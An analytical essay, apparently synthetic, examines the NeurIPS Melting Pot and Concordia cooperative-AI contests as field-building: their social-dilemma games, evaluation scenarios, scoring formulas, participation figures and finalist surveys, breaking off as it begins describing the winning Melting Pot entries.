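# The Melting Pot and Concordia contests as field-building for cooperative AI

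## Cooperative AI and its two NeurIPS contests

In the Melting Pot contest (2023) and the Concordia contest (2024), machine-learning researchers built agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar agents. Both contests ran at NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine-learning conferences. Melting Pot contestants mostly used multi-agent reinforcement learning, training several agents by trial and reward in a shared environment. Concordia contestants built language-model agents, each a language model wrapped in code (a scaffold) that gives it memory, instructions and a way to act. The organisers wanted better agents, better ways of measuring them, and more people working on the subject. The last aim makes the contests an example of field-building, which is work meant to increase the number, skill or resources of people researching a subject.

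Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems able to achieve joint benefits with other systems and with people. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues set out its agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They distinguish it from AI alignment, where a human has priority and the task is to make the machine's preferences match the human's. Cooperative AI takes everyone's preferences as given and studies how parties who want different things can still do well together. They also describe a research field as partly "a bet about where productive conversations lie".

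### A river, an orchard and seven players

Games range from pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the rest, to pure conflict, as in chess. In mixed-motive settings, which fall between the two, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues argue that most of life happens in these settings.

Clean Up is a good example of the four games in the Melting Pot contest. It goes back to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules for seven players. Each player earns one point per apple. The apples grow in an orchard, while pollution steadily fills a river some distance away. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) explains, for a version with human players, that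 the apples regrow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Past a certain level of pollution, they stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but has to leave the orchard to get close enough. Players can also zap one another with a beam that removes the target for 50 time steps, a crude way to punish someone who doesn't clean or to get rid of a rival.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each player who cleans makes 14 more apples grow, which all seven players share equally, but uses time in which they could have picked 5. A cleaner then gives up 5 apples to gain 2. If all seven clean, each ends with 14 − 5 = 9. If six clean and one stays in the orchard, the one who stayed gets 12 and the cleaners get 7 each. If nobody cleans, everyone gets 0, and a lone cleaner would end at −3. Whatever the others do, each player is 3 apples better off not cleaning, but if all seven act on that, they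 get nothing instead of the 63 apples they could have shared. This is a social dilemma, and the real game is more complicated because the players also have to settle who goes to the river and when.

An agent skilled at serving its own interests will tend to find the orchard and stay there. Skill at pure competition doesn't help much either, partly because games like chess hardly involve trust or commitment. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Dafoe and colleagues suggest this tractability is a likely reason researchers took to such games. Clean Up has no comparably safe strategy for doing well. An agent that always cleans feeds free riders, one that never cleans can starve the group, and which mistake is worse depends on what the other agents do.

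*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents trained to maximise collective reward were often less robust with unfamiliar agents than those trained on their own reward. A plausible reason is that an agent trained entirely among altruists has never had to deal with a free rider.

Dafoe and colleagues offer one piece of evidence on whether the middle ground was neglected, in the sense of receiving few people and little money relative to its importance. They sorted multi-agent papers by keyword and counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They call the keyword method a rough proxy, and citation shares don't directly measure researchers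 or funding, so this supports a lean towards conflict games but little more. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds a practical explanation for the lean. Competitive games are easy to benchmark, since one only has to check whether the AI beat its opponent. Clean Up has no winner in that sense, so measuring progress on it requires a different kind of test.

### Testing agents on strangers

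Both contests tested agents in scenarios, which Leibo and colleagues summarise as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The substrate is the environment and its rules without the agents, which here means the river, the orchard, the pollution and the beam. The background population consists of agents that the organisers supply and that a contestant's agents meet in the test. The contestant's own agents are called focal agents. Each scenario also fixes the mix of focal and background agents.

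In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both modes with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. A driving habit that is harmless in one car may be disastrous when ten thousand cars share it, and the company cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a handful among human drivers or most of the traffic.

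Agapiou and colleagues describe Clean Up scenarios that show how much the right behaviour shifts with the company:

| Mode | Focal / background agents | What the background agents do | What serves the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 3 / 4 | Clean a great deal, however the visitors behave | Eat; cleaning wastes their time |
| Resident | 4 / 3 | Eat and never clean | Clean together, then return before the apples are gone |
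| Visitor | 3 / 4 | Alternate 200 steps of cleaning with 200 of eating | Clean while the others eat |
| Resident | 6 / 1 | Cleans when at least two others do | Keep at least two cleaners at the river |
| Resident | 5 / 2 | Clean when at least three focal agents do | Keep at least three cleaners at the river |

In the first row, visitors do best by staying in the orchard and eating. This is also best for the group, because the background agents rarely eat and keep the river clean whatever the visitors do. The test therefore rewards reading the situation correctly, which only sometimes means being generous.

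Contestants could train on the substrate as much as they liked, but they could not inspect the held-out scenarios, which the organisers kept back for testing. Otherwise a contestant could fit an agent to the habits of the particular agents it would meet in the test. Agapiou and colleagues worry that overfitting can happen even without cheating, because agents that train together can become overfitted to one another and look cooperative until they meet an unfamiliar agent.

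*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same vocabulary to text-based worlds, where a substrate might be a group of friends choosing a pub or a workforce deciding whether to strike. It also explains the purpose of the two modes more precisely. A resident scenario tests whether the focal majority can keep cooperating when the background agents are uncooperative, and whether its cooperation stays stable when they are cooperative. A visitor scenario with cooperative background agents tests whether a newcomer can learn the local conventions, even if its own way of cooperating worked well elsewhere.

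### What the organisers meant by cooperative intelligence

Both contest reports start from the work of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists of machine intelligence. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* gives their definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which both reports cite, is their fuller treatment. The definition doesn't restrict which goals count or at whose expense the agent achieves them. A skilled free rider in Clean Up could be highly intelligent by this definition.

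The informal working definition of cooperative intelligence in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) adds two conditions to Legg and Hutter's. The agent has to reach its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", and it has to manage this alongside many different agents, not only in many different environments. Social welfare here means the sum of the rewards of all agents, focal and background.

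The contest included the second addition (other agents) directly, through the background populations, but the first only indirectly. It ranked entries by focal return, the average reward of the focal agents alone, and the organisers relied on using only scenarios where an agent can reach its goals while promoting social welfare. This works only if focal agents have no good way to earn a high return at the others' expense, and neither the choice of scenarios nor the ranking formula ensures that.

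Smith and colleagues adjusted the wording a year later. They refer to goals that represent "mutual gains" with different sets of co-players, and they aim for scenarios in which a focal agent does well if and only if it takes the chances for mutual gain that arise. The earlier condition lacked the "only if". This standard is hard for a scenario designer to meet, and Smith and colleagues present the definition as an ideal that the contest approximated.

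### Who ran the contests, and what they wanted

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind sponsored both contests. According to an early foundation web page, the foundation was publicly announced in a *Nature* commentary on 4 May 2021, and an initial $15 million came from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. A later page credits the $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures and lists prizes and tournaments among the ways the foundation might help the field grow.

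The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the main university partner for the Melting Pot contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* page dates the start of development to 31 August 2023 and the final evaluation to 14–20 November, before the conference in December. The University of California, Berkeley and University College London joined MIT for the Concordia contest. A hackathon came first, on 6–8 September 2024, according to *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024*, an announcement from CBMM, an MIT research centre. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* page lists development from 18 September to 31 October, and the closing session took place on 15 December.

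Eight of the nine Melting Pot organisers also organised Concordia, and the ninth joined its advisory board. Joel Leibo, first author of the original Melting Pot paper, helped organise both contests and advises the foundation. Allan Dafoe, first author of the 2020 agenda, is one of the foundation's trustees. Such overlap is probably normal in a young field, but it means that most first-hand accounts of how the contests went come from people who designed the tests and had reasons to want the field to grow.

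Trivedi and colleagues give their objective as "to promote (differential) progress on the cooperative intelligence of AI systems". The foundation explains differential progress as making faster progress on capabilities that raise social welfare than on those that serve deception or coercion equally well. Its contest page, written for prospective entrants, gives a broader set of aims, which are to drive progress, "build consensus on metrics for cooperation, and engage the wider research community".

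The Concordia page repeats that list almost word for word. The abstract on NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* page mentions advancing research on the cooperative intelligence of language-model agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* post ranked the aims on 20 March 2025, three months after the closing session. The primary goal was "to build a community of researchers interested in working on cooperation amongst language models". The secondary goal was to obtain agents for a technical report on which designs lead to more cooperation.

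The organisers may have had that order in mind all along, or community may have been the part that looked strongest afterwards; it's hard to tell from outside. The order affects how to judge the result. If the aim is differential progress, the test is what the winning agents do, but a contest meant to build a community could succeed even with mediocre agents, provided the people who built them keep working on cooperative AI.

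### From noticing a contest to doing useful work

A contest builds a field when people notice it, enter it, learn something about the subject, stay with the subject and eventually produce useful work. Each step needs its own evidence, because the effect stops if any one of them fails.

A record of who heard about the contest and what they worked on before would show whether it brought the field to the notice of new people. If most of them already did multi-agent research, the contest mainly publicised the field to people already in it. Working submissions are a better measure of entry than registrations, because registering takes almost no effort. The Melting Pot contest drew over 600 participants, and 23 teams took part in the final evaluation. The organisers tried to make entry cheaper and more attractive by offering $10,000 in prizes for each contest, computing credits, travel grants and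 co-authorship on the contest report.

Learning is harder to observe. A good score is some evidence of it, but a contestant who has spent ten weeks tuning an agent to four game maps may mainly have learned the maps. That would be benchmark engineering, which raises a score by exploiting the particulars of a test without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Interviewing or surveying contestants before and after the contest would help, as would checking whether their designs contain ideas that make sense outside it.

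Later papers, doctoral topics, grants and jobs show whether people stay in the field, but simply counting them can badly mislead, because people who spend their free time on a contest about cooperation were presumably interested already. When the foundation decides which research to support, it asks "Is this work likely to be done anyway?", and the same question applies to people. Answering it properly requires a comparison group, such as applicants who just missed out on computing credits, or at least contestants' own accounts of what they would otherwise have done. Judging the last link, useful work, means asking whether the later results help with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive settings and whether anyone besides the organisers builds on them.

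Losses compound at each step between entering a contest and doing useful work in the field. If, to use invented fractions, a quarter of 200 entrants submitted a serious agent, half of those learned something general, a fifth of those stayed in the field, and half of those did useful work, two or three people would remain. They would make little difference in an established field but might justify the contest's whole cost in one as small as cooperative AI, so entry figures are weak evidence for or against a contest's value. Even if no entrants go on to do useful work in the field, a contest can still be worthwhile if it produces a test or software that people who never entered find worth using.

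## Who entered, and how many reached the final round

Melting Pot had 23 teams finish and Concordia had 25, although the organisers' headline participation figures differ by a factor of three. The table combines Trivedi and colleagues' counts for Melting Pot with Smith and colleagues' counts for Concordia.

| Stage | Melting Pot (2023) | Concordia (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| "Participants" | Over 600 | 197 |
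| Teams | Over 100 | No figure |
| Teams submitting during development | 73 | No figure |
| Submission attempts | No figure | 878 |
| Teams in the practice round on held-out scenarios | 23 | No such round |
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |

Melting Pot had about 26 participants per final team and Concordia had about 8 (the first row divided by the last). Neither report defines "participant", so the contests may have counted them differently, and these ratios don't show that Concordia was much better at keeping people.

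### What the organisers counted

The Melting Pot organisers counted over 100 teams, but only 73 submitted an agent during development, so the 600 participants must include people who never submitted anything. The 600 figure most likely counts everyone who registered on AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest.

Partway through the contest, AIcrowd announced on the contest page that teams could have up to ten members instead of five. The 23 final teams therefore had at most 230 members, so roughly 370 or more of the 600 participants didn't reach the final. The real number is probably a good deal higher, since it's unlikely that every team was full.

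Concordia ran on another platform, Codabench. Smith and colleagues write that the 197 participants "together made 878 submission attempts". This total shows that contestants tested their agents many times, but not how many of the 197 submitted. The rules allowed one submission every 24 hours during development, which lasted 44 days on the Cooperative AI Foundation's published timetable and 62 days by the dates in the contest report. Between 15 and 20 teams submitting daily could have made all 878 attempts.

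Organizers of contests like these often count entrants loosely. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Suárez, Choe and colleagues, 2025) reports "over 200 participants and submissions". That contest took place in the same year as Melting Pot and also tested agents against unfamiliar opponents. The *Leaderboard* page of the 2025 NeurIPS EEG competition, which used recordings of brain activity, gives a single figure of 1,183 "teams/participants". A claim that Melting Pot drew three times as many people as Neural MMO would therefore be unreliable.

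The final-round counts are more reliable, because each of those teams had to supply agents that the organisers could run. In the Melting Pot contest, the number of teams fell from 73 to 23 between the development phase and the practice round, when teams had ten days to test their agents on 12 held-out scenarios and adjust them. The organisers don't seem to have eliminated anyone. According to AIcrowd, they would enter a team's three best submissions in the final if the team didn't choose its own. All 73 teams could have reached the final under that rule, but Trivedi and colleagues evaluated only the 23 that chose their submissions. The other 50 had apparently stopped taking part.

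Why they stopped is unknown, but few of them seem to have been strong contenders. Eight teams beat the best published baseline in development, and eight beat it in the final. This is only weak evidence, because the two rounds used different scenarios and may not have had the same eight teams on top. AIcrowd also encouraged newcomers to train a basic agent with the supplied code and get onto the leaderboard quickly, so a development entry could represent very little work. The published counts don't distinguish people who submitted the sample agent and moved on, which is little loss to the field, from capable teams that ran out of computing power, which is a greater one.

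### Prizes, credits and cheaper entry

The Melting Pot contest divided its $10,000 in prize money into awards of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. That isn't much pay for a team working two months or more, so the offer of co-authorship may have mattered at least as much. The organisers of both contests planned to submit their reports to the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track. Nine contestants became co-authors on the Melting Pot report, and the Concordia report lists about 70 contestants under notable contributions. A NeurIPS paper helps a doctoral student more than it helps most software engineers, so this reward probably appealed most to people already planning research careers.

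The Cooperative AI Foundation also advertised up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants for Melting Pot, to support people from underrepresented groups. AIcrowd restricted the credits to applicants from a list of eligible countries. AIcrowd's launch post, *Welcome to MeltingPot Challenge 2023*, also gives $50,000 for computing, but the official AIcrowd rules page lists only $20,000 for travel and computing combined. Trivedi and colleagues repeat "up to $50K", which is the maximum offered, not the amount teams received.

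In its call for entries to Concordia, the Cooperative AI Foundation again offered $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants. According to its later wrap-up, contestants received $33,000 in computing support. If the two computing figures cover the same thing, about a third of the credits went unused.

Timing may have limited how much the credits helped. Melting Pot teams were due to receive theirs on 25 September 2023, at least six weeks before development ended. The Concordia application deadline was 5 October 2024, 17 days into development, which left 26 days on the original timetable. Anyone who needed credits to start would have lost over a third of the development time, though the contest report gives a later end date, which would make that share smaller.

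Reducing the computation a task needs also helps people with little money. Melting Pot agents see the world as an image of 88 by 88 pixels with three colour values each, or 23,232 numbers at every step. The image consists of square tiles, 8 pixels on each side. The organisers' starter kit shrank each tile to one pixel, which cut the input 64-fold, to 11 by 11 pixels, or 363 numbers. Trivedi and colleagues found no significant difference in performance. The test servers still produced full-size images, so the kit put the same shrinking step inside the submitted agent.

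Trivedi and colleagues credit this change with attracting academic labs and independent researchers and with raising participation overall. That's plausible, because training time is a serious obstacle for someone with a single computer. But they don't report how much time the change saved or how many entrants relied on it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The influence of the kit's sample agents, which learned through a common reinforcement learning method called PPO, is clearer, because most submissions were based on them. Training wasn't compulsory, though, and teams that wrote their agents' rules by hand, as the winners did, needed far less computing power.

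The Concordia organisers ran every agent on the same language model, so richer teams could not gain an advantage by using a better one. The model was Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Contestants submitted only the scaffold, and the rules capped how often an agent could call the model at each step. Smith and colleagues compared Gemma with alternatives including Llama and Mistral models and chose it for its performance at the price. They also provided an online notebook where newcomers could build an agent with little or no programming.

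These measures seem to have helped small entrants, since the winners of the first, second and third Concordia prizes each entered alone and finished ahead of groups from several universities. But the measures also left every contestant with the weaknesses of one small model, Gemma. Finalists described the model's behaviour and reasoning as their hardest problem, and often found that an agent said one thing in conversation and then did another. Some of their effort must have gone into coping with these weaknesses, and it's unclear how much of what they learned would carry over to a stronger model.

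### The hackathon with Apart Research

The Cooperative AI Foundation and Apart Research, which holds short research competitions on AI safety, ran a hackathon before the Concordia contest. According to the CBMM announcement, the hackathon offered a share of $2,000 to winning teams and practice building agents in Concordia, and contest entrants didn't have to attend.

This was a sensible way to start, given how much trouble contestants later had with the software. It is hard to establish how well it worked. In its wrap-up, the foundation mentions "brilliant ideas for agents" from teams that had met either at the hackathon or in the contest's Slack group, but it doesn't separate the two, or say how many people attended the hackathon or how many of its teams went on to the contest. Two of the named contestants, Akash Kundu and Jord Nguyen, are affiliated with Apart Research, which links the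 organisation to the contest but doesn't show that either of them came through the hackathon.

*Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* reports that another Apart event, a weekend hackathon on business ideas, drew 101 signups and 11 final entries. Participants may have worked in teams, so more than 11 people may have finished. If the Concordia hackathon produced a similar number of projects, it could have supplied anywhere from none to nearly half of the 25 final teams.

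### Newcomers and established researchers

Trivedi and colleagues count a diverse intake among Melting Pot's successes. They describe independent researchers and people from industry and academic labs, "both with strong background and new interest in the area alike". The newcomers matter most for field-building, but they don't say how many there were. They give no breakdown by employer, country or experience, and they list the report's nine contestant authors without affiliations. With over 600 registrations, there were probably at least some newcomers, but the number could be anywhere from a handful to several hundred.

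Concordia's organisers published much more. Smith and colleagues list 70 contestants with their affiliations, drawn from a post-contest survey and the list of notable contributions. The University of Toronto and the Communication University of China have six each, and University College London and the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia have four each. Three people worked at Bancolombia, a Colombian bank. Others came from engineering colleges in Nepal and India and from small companies. The contest reached beyond the universities that organised it, even if these 70 are the more visible contestants rather than a random sample of the 197.

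The largest group in the table is the 22 people marked "Independent", who make up 31% of the names. The label isn't a reliable way to identify newcomers. It covers Peter Stone, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who had worked on teams of cooperating robots for decades, and the winner, Taehun Cha, whom the foundation's wrap-up describes as a PhD candidate at Korea University. Perhaps "Independent" was the entry for anyone who didn't supply an affiliation.

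The contest report's bibliography shows that at least two others labelled independent had already published on multi-agent systems. Jiaxun Cui wrote *Communication and generalization in multi-agent learning*, which appeared at a conference on autonomous agents in 2024. Fangwei Zhong co-created *MATE* (2022), a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning. With Stone, at least three of the 22 people labelled independent had done earlier multi-agent work. There may be more, because this check finds only people the organisers cited.

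A university address also doesn't show that someone had worked on cooperation before. A student who had only studied language models could be exactly the kind of newcomer the organisers wanted. Asking entrants about their earlier work would be more reliable than inferring it from their affiliation. The evidence suggests that Concordia drew both specialists and people from outside the usual labs, but it isn't good enough to estimate how many there were of each.

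### What the Concordia finalists reported

Twenty of the 25 final teams answered the survey after the contest. That is a good response rate, but the survey covered only teams that finished, so it missed any that gave up because they couldn't afford to test their agent or couldn't get the software to run. The answers therefore probably understate how many people these obstacles stopped.

Fourteen teams felt short of computing resources and six had enough. Smith and colleagues got these numbers through sentiment analysis, classifying the tone of free-text comments. Nobody had to state how much computing power they had or needed, so some of the 14 may have been in serious difficulty while others merely wanted more. Still, teams mentioned specific effects, such as less testing and fewer experiments with models.

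Many finalists felt constrained even though part of the computing budget apparently went unspent. One possible explanation is eligibility. The organisers meant the credits for under-resourced and underrepresented groups, so a team at a well-known university might have had neither credits nor a free machine. The early deadline could also have excluded teams that discovered their needs late. Contestants also ran into quotas on the number of graphics processors they could use on Google's cloud service, and more credits wouldn't have raised those quotas.

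Other complaints concerned the contest itself:

- Concordia had a steep learning curve, and bugs in the tutorials made it steeper.
- The organisers changed the evaluation model partway through, so contestants could no longer compare new scores with old ones.
- The leaderboard didn't always update properly.
- Contestants had trouble reproducing the online test on their own machines, and some logs were incomplete.

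The second complaint is in tension with one of the organisers' reasons for using a single model, which was to keep evaluations consistent. Smith and colleagues don't explain what changed or when. A development score that shifts for reasons unrelated to the agent is particularly hard on beginners, who have less experience in judging whether an idea was bad or the test had changed. The foundation acknowledges in its wrap-up that accepting code while the underlying software was still changing caused significant technical difficulties.

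All 20 teams in the survey studied logs or replays of their agents, 18 ran small experiments or simulations, and 15 used the research literature to check their ideas. The last figure is mildly encouraging, since the contest was meant to draw people into the field, but the survey results don't show whether those teams read about cooperation or about prompting language models.

Teams also learned from their rivals by watching the leaderboard and trying to guess other teams' methods from the names of their agents. A few teams chose misleading or obscure names to prevent this. For the Melting Pot contest, AIcrowd removed sample videos from its leaderboard so that teams wouldn't reveal their agents' behaviour, but prize winners later had to release their code under an open licence. Concordia's organisers reserved the right to withhold prizes from teams that kept their code secret.

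Smith and colleagues then compared contestants' self-rated skills with their final rank. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative correlation means that teams with higher self-ratings tended to place better.

| Self-rated skill | Correlation with final rank |
|---|---|
| Open-source codebases | −0.95 |
| Programming | −0.81 |
| Academic research | −0.32 |
| Machine learning | −0.10 |
| Game theory | +0.20 |
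| Working with language models | +0.48 |

Good programmers appeared to do better in the contest, and entrants with language model experience appeared to do worse. This is not enough evidence to justify recruiting software engineers before game theorists.

The strongest correlation, −0.95, is too strong to be believable. It would mean that one self-rating accounted for about 90% of the variation in rank. Yet Smith and colleagues warn that their rating system is sensitive to noise, and the eventual winner was only fourth before the last round. It's hard to see how a rough self-assessment could predict a noisy ranking that well. Perhaps only a few teams answered the question, since the report doesn't give the number of answers behind each correlation. With five answers, even a correlation of −0.81 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

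The weaker correlations are uncertain even if all 20 teams answered. In that case, the true correlation for academic research could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.67 to +0.14. The correlation for language models would be statistically significant if tested alone, but the table covers six skills, and six independent tests have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. People also differ in how generously they rate themselves, and those who answered after the results came out may have changed how they saw their own abilities.

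Two further findings have similar problems. Teams that tried alternative core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, against 22.0 for the rest, but the report doesn't give the size of either group, and a couple of low-ranked teams could account for the gap. Teams that spent between 11% and 50% of their time on debugging did better than those that spent very little or over 75%, but this may only mean that teams with broken agents had to debug for longer.

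Smith and colleagues collected finalists' self-ratings in game theory and machine learning but published only their correlations with rank. For field-building, the ratings themselves would be more useful, because the number of finalists who rated themselves as beginners in either subject would give at least a rough idea of how many had come from outside the field.

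## How the Melting Pot contest was scored and won

Each of the 23 final teams submitted agents for the same four games, and its rank depended on how much those agents earned. The winning team, Marlshmallows, submitted untrained agents that followed hand-written rules, including rules for recognising one another and attacking everyone else.

### The four games

Trivedi and colleagues chose four games from the more than 50 in the Melting Pot suite, looking for games that were solvable and required different kinds of cooperation. One was Clean Up, which has a river and an orchard.

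In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players walk around a map collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with an interaction beam, both receive a payoff that depends on the resources they are carrying. According to Agapiou and colleagues, two pure cooperators get 3 each and two pure defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

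Most players carry a mixture, and the share of each colour works like a probability. Everyone starts with one resource of each colour. A player who picks up two more green ones is then three-quarters a cooperator, and a player who picks up two more red ones is three-quarters a defector. If these two meet, the first gets

0.75 × (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0) + 0.25 × (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1) ≈ 1.06

and the second, by the same calculation, gets about 3.56. Both then leave the map for 50 steps and come back with one resource of each colour.

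Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen players and 348 berry plants, a third of them red, a third green and a third blue at the start. In each step, an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. A completely unripe field produces about one ripe berry every five steps when the three colours are equally common, and about three when all the plants are the same colour. Everyone therefore gains if the players agree on a colour, but eight of them earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight earn 2 for green and 1 for any other. Replanting also takes time that a player could spend eating. Players can zap each other here too. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and if a second hit follows within 50 steps, the target loses 10 points.

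In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and paint walls in their own colour. Once the paint has dried for 25 steps, a wall gives its owner points at random moments for as long as the owner holds it. Zapping a wall twice destroys it permanently, and zapping a player twice removes them for the rest of the episode and frees all their walls. Players can easily stay in their own rooms and paint the walls there. A player who breaks into a neighbour's room can earn more, but may start a wider fight that leaves fewer walls for everybody.

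### How the organisers made the background agents

For each background agent, or bot, the organisers first described the behaviour they wanted. Sometimes a suitable reward was enough to produce it. For more complicated behaviour, such as cleaning the river only when others are cleaning, they used a method they call "puppet". They trained a neural network to pursue several simple goals, switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for following the current one. During play, a short Python script chose the goal using if-then rules. These rules could use the game's internal record of events, whereas a contestant's agent saw only its own patch of the map.

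Some bots behaved as they did because of the players they trained with. The aggressive bot in Territory: Rooms received only the game's ordinary reward, but Agapiou and colleagues trained it alongside players that earned a bonus for zapping, and it learned to fight.

A bot also had to behave as intended with agents its designers had never seen. Trivedi and colleagues therefore trained some bots alongside agents that pursued only the game's own reward, as stand-ins for what contestants might submit. They then watched each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected any that didn't behave as designed.

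This is a sensible way to get varied and reliable behaviour, but it also lets a person who knows a puppet's few if-then rules write down the best reply. A learning agent has to discover the same reply from pixels, through trial and reward.

### Public and held-out scenarios

Contestants had the code and descriptions for the 22 public scenarios, so they knew a good deal about the bots in them. Nine of these scenarios were in Clean Up, six in the Prisoner's Dilemma, four in Territory: Rooms and three in Allelopathic Harvest. The organisers made another 51 scenarios for the held-out test.

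| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | What contestants could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | The bots' code and behaviour, and their own scores |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out, three from each game | 20 | Their own scores |
| Final | All 51 held-out | 80 | Error messages only |

AIcrowd moved the submission deadline to 18 November and the final evaluation to 22–28 November, eight days later than originally planned.

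Contestants had already received scores on 12 of the final's 51 scenarios, nearly a quarter, and at two submissions a day they could use that feedback repeatedly. The organisers also drew the held-out scenarios from the same distribution as the public ones. These scenarios varied the number of focal agents, for instance, or mixed bots that reciprocate with bots that follow a convention. Contestants' agents therefore met new individuals, but mostly of kinds their designers had seen before.

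The public scenarios also came with notes by Agapiou and colleagues on how to do well in them, and several of these notes recommend treating outsiders differently or describe a chance to exploit them:

- In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, six focal players meet two unconditional defectors. The focal players should cooperate with one another and defect against the bots, once they have found out which players those are.
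- In one Territory: Rooms scenario, eight focal players share the map with a bot that does nothing. Anyone can easily remove it, which leaves more land for the rest. The designers wanted to know whether this windfall would upset the peace among the eight.
- In one Clean Up scenario, two focal visitors join five bots that clean when enough others do. The visitors only need to help once at the start, because the bots then keep one another going and the visitors can safely live off their work.

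The notes are sound advice on earning points, and defecting against a defector is hardly antisocial. But the third note shows why choosing scenarios where an agent *can* do well while promoting social welfare wasn't enough: an agent can also do very well by letting others do the work.

### From points to a rank

Take a scenario with N players, of which m are focal, and let Rᵢ be the reward that player i can expect to earn in an episode. The two central quantities, as Trivedi and colleagues define them, are then:

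- **Focal return** = (the sum of Rᵢ over the m focal players) ÷ m
- **Social welfare** = the sum of Rᵢ over all N players

Only focal return counted towards the ranking. Trivedi and colleagues chose the simple sum as their measure of social welfare for convenience, and they mention alternatives such as Rawlsian welfare, which is based on how the worst-off player fares.

Raw points aren't comparable between games, so the organisers rescaled them. For each scenario they looked up how the baselines had done, meaning the agents that Agapiou and colleagues had tested earlier, and calculated

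scenario score = (entry's focal return − worst baseline's) ÷ (best baseline's − worst baseline's).

An entry that matches the worst baseline scores 0, one that matches the best scores 1, and scores have no upper limit. AIcrowd averaged the scenario scores within each game and then averaged the results across the four games.

The organisers had to correct this calculation during the contest. According to AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, the leaderboard had used a random agent as the lower bound and an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario, as the upper bound. That training should give the exploiter an advantage over other agents. In most scenarios these two were the worst and best baselines, but in some they weren't. Agapiou and colleagues list several where the exploiter did no better than the random agent, including the Clean Up scenario with three free riders.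 AIcrowd expected the ranking to stay more or less the same, because the correction rescales every team's result in a scenario equally. But rescaling only some scenarios changes how much each one contributes to the average, so a close ranking could have changed.

The lack of an upper limit on scores matters more. If one team scores 1.1 in all four games and another scores 2.6, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the second team wins with an average of 1.2, despite doing much worse than the best baseline in two of the four games. Very high scores are easiest to get where all the baselines did badly. If the worst baseline earned 2 points in a scenario and the best earned 4, a competent agent that earns 12 scores 5, which can make up for several failures elsewhere.

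Each game counted for a quarter of the total score, so a scenario counted for more if its game had fewer scenarios. In the public set, one Allelopathic Harvest scenario was worth as much as three Clean Up scenarios.

### Eight teams above the baseline

Eight of the 23 teams finished with scores above 1.0. Trivedi and colleagues found that the leading teams' 95% confidence intervals overlapped very little. The ranking also held when they left the best and worst quarters of the episodes out of the average, though the teams were then much closer together. Luck in individual episodes therefore probably didn't decide the result. Neither check covers the choice of games and scenarios, and a different choice could well have produced a different winner.

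A score of 1.0 is hard to judge. The best baseline could be a different agent in each scenario, so a team that averaged above 1.0 did better overall than any single baseline. In most scenarios the best baseline was also an exploiter, which had trained on the situation that the contestants' agents were seeing for the first time. But Agapiou and colleagues describe their results as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve without careful tuning. In Clean Up, the only ordinary baselines that did significantly better than random were those trained on the group's average reward instead of their own. A team that studied the game for two months had a fair chance of doing better.

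Trivedi and colleagues report that the top two teams owed their places to strong results in a few games and did very badly in others. They suggest overfitting as the likely cause, but there is a more mundane explanation for one of the two teams. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, Qin, Deng and Deng (2024) report that team rookie, which by their account came second, did poorly in Allelopathic Harvest because it had accidentally swapped the codes for red and blue berries and noticed only on the last day.

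To find out what each team was good at, Trivedi and colleagues labelled the scenarios by what they required and fitted a statistical model to the results of eight teams. The winner, Marlshmallows, came out worst of the eight at the Prisoner's Dilemma but very good at visiting, defending itself and adapting. A team with a low overall rank came out best at Allelopathic Harvest.

These profiles predicted a team's results on held-out scenarios better than the team's average score did, with a mean squared error of 0.025 against 0.042. Each team's profile is based on only 51 results, with about five held out at a time, so the finer differences between teams may not mean much.

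### Two hand-written entries and three trained ones

The teams describe their entries in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. The differences between the entries are clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Territory: Rooms.

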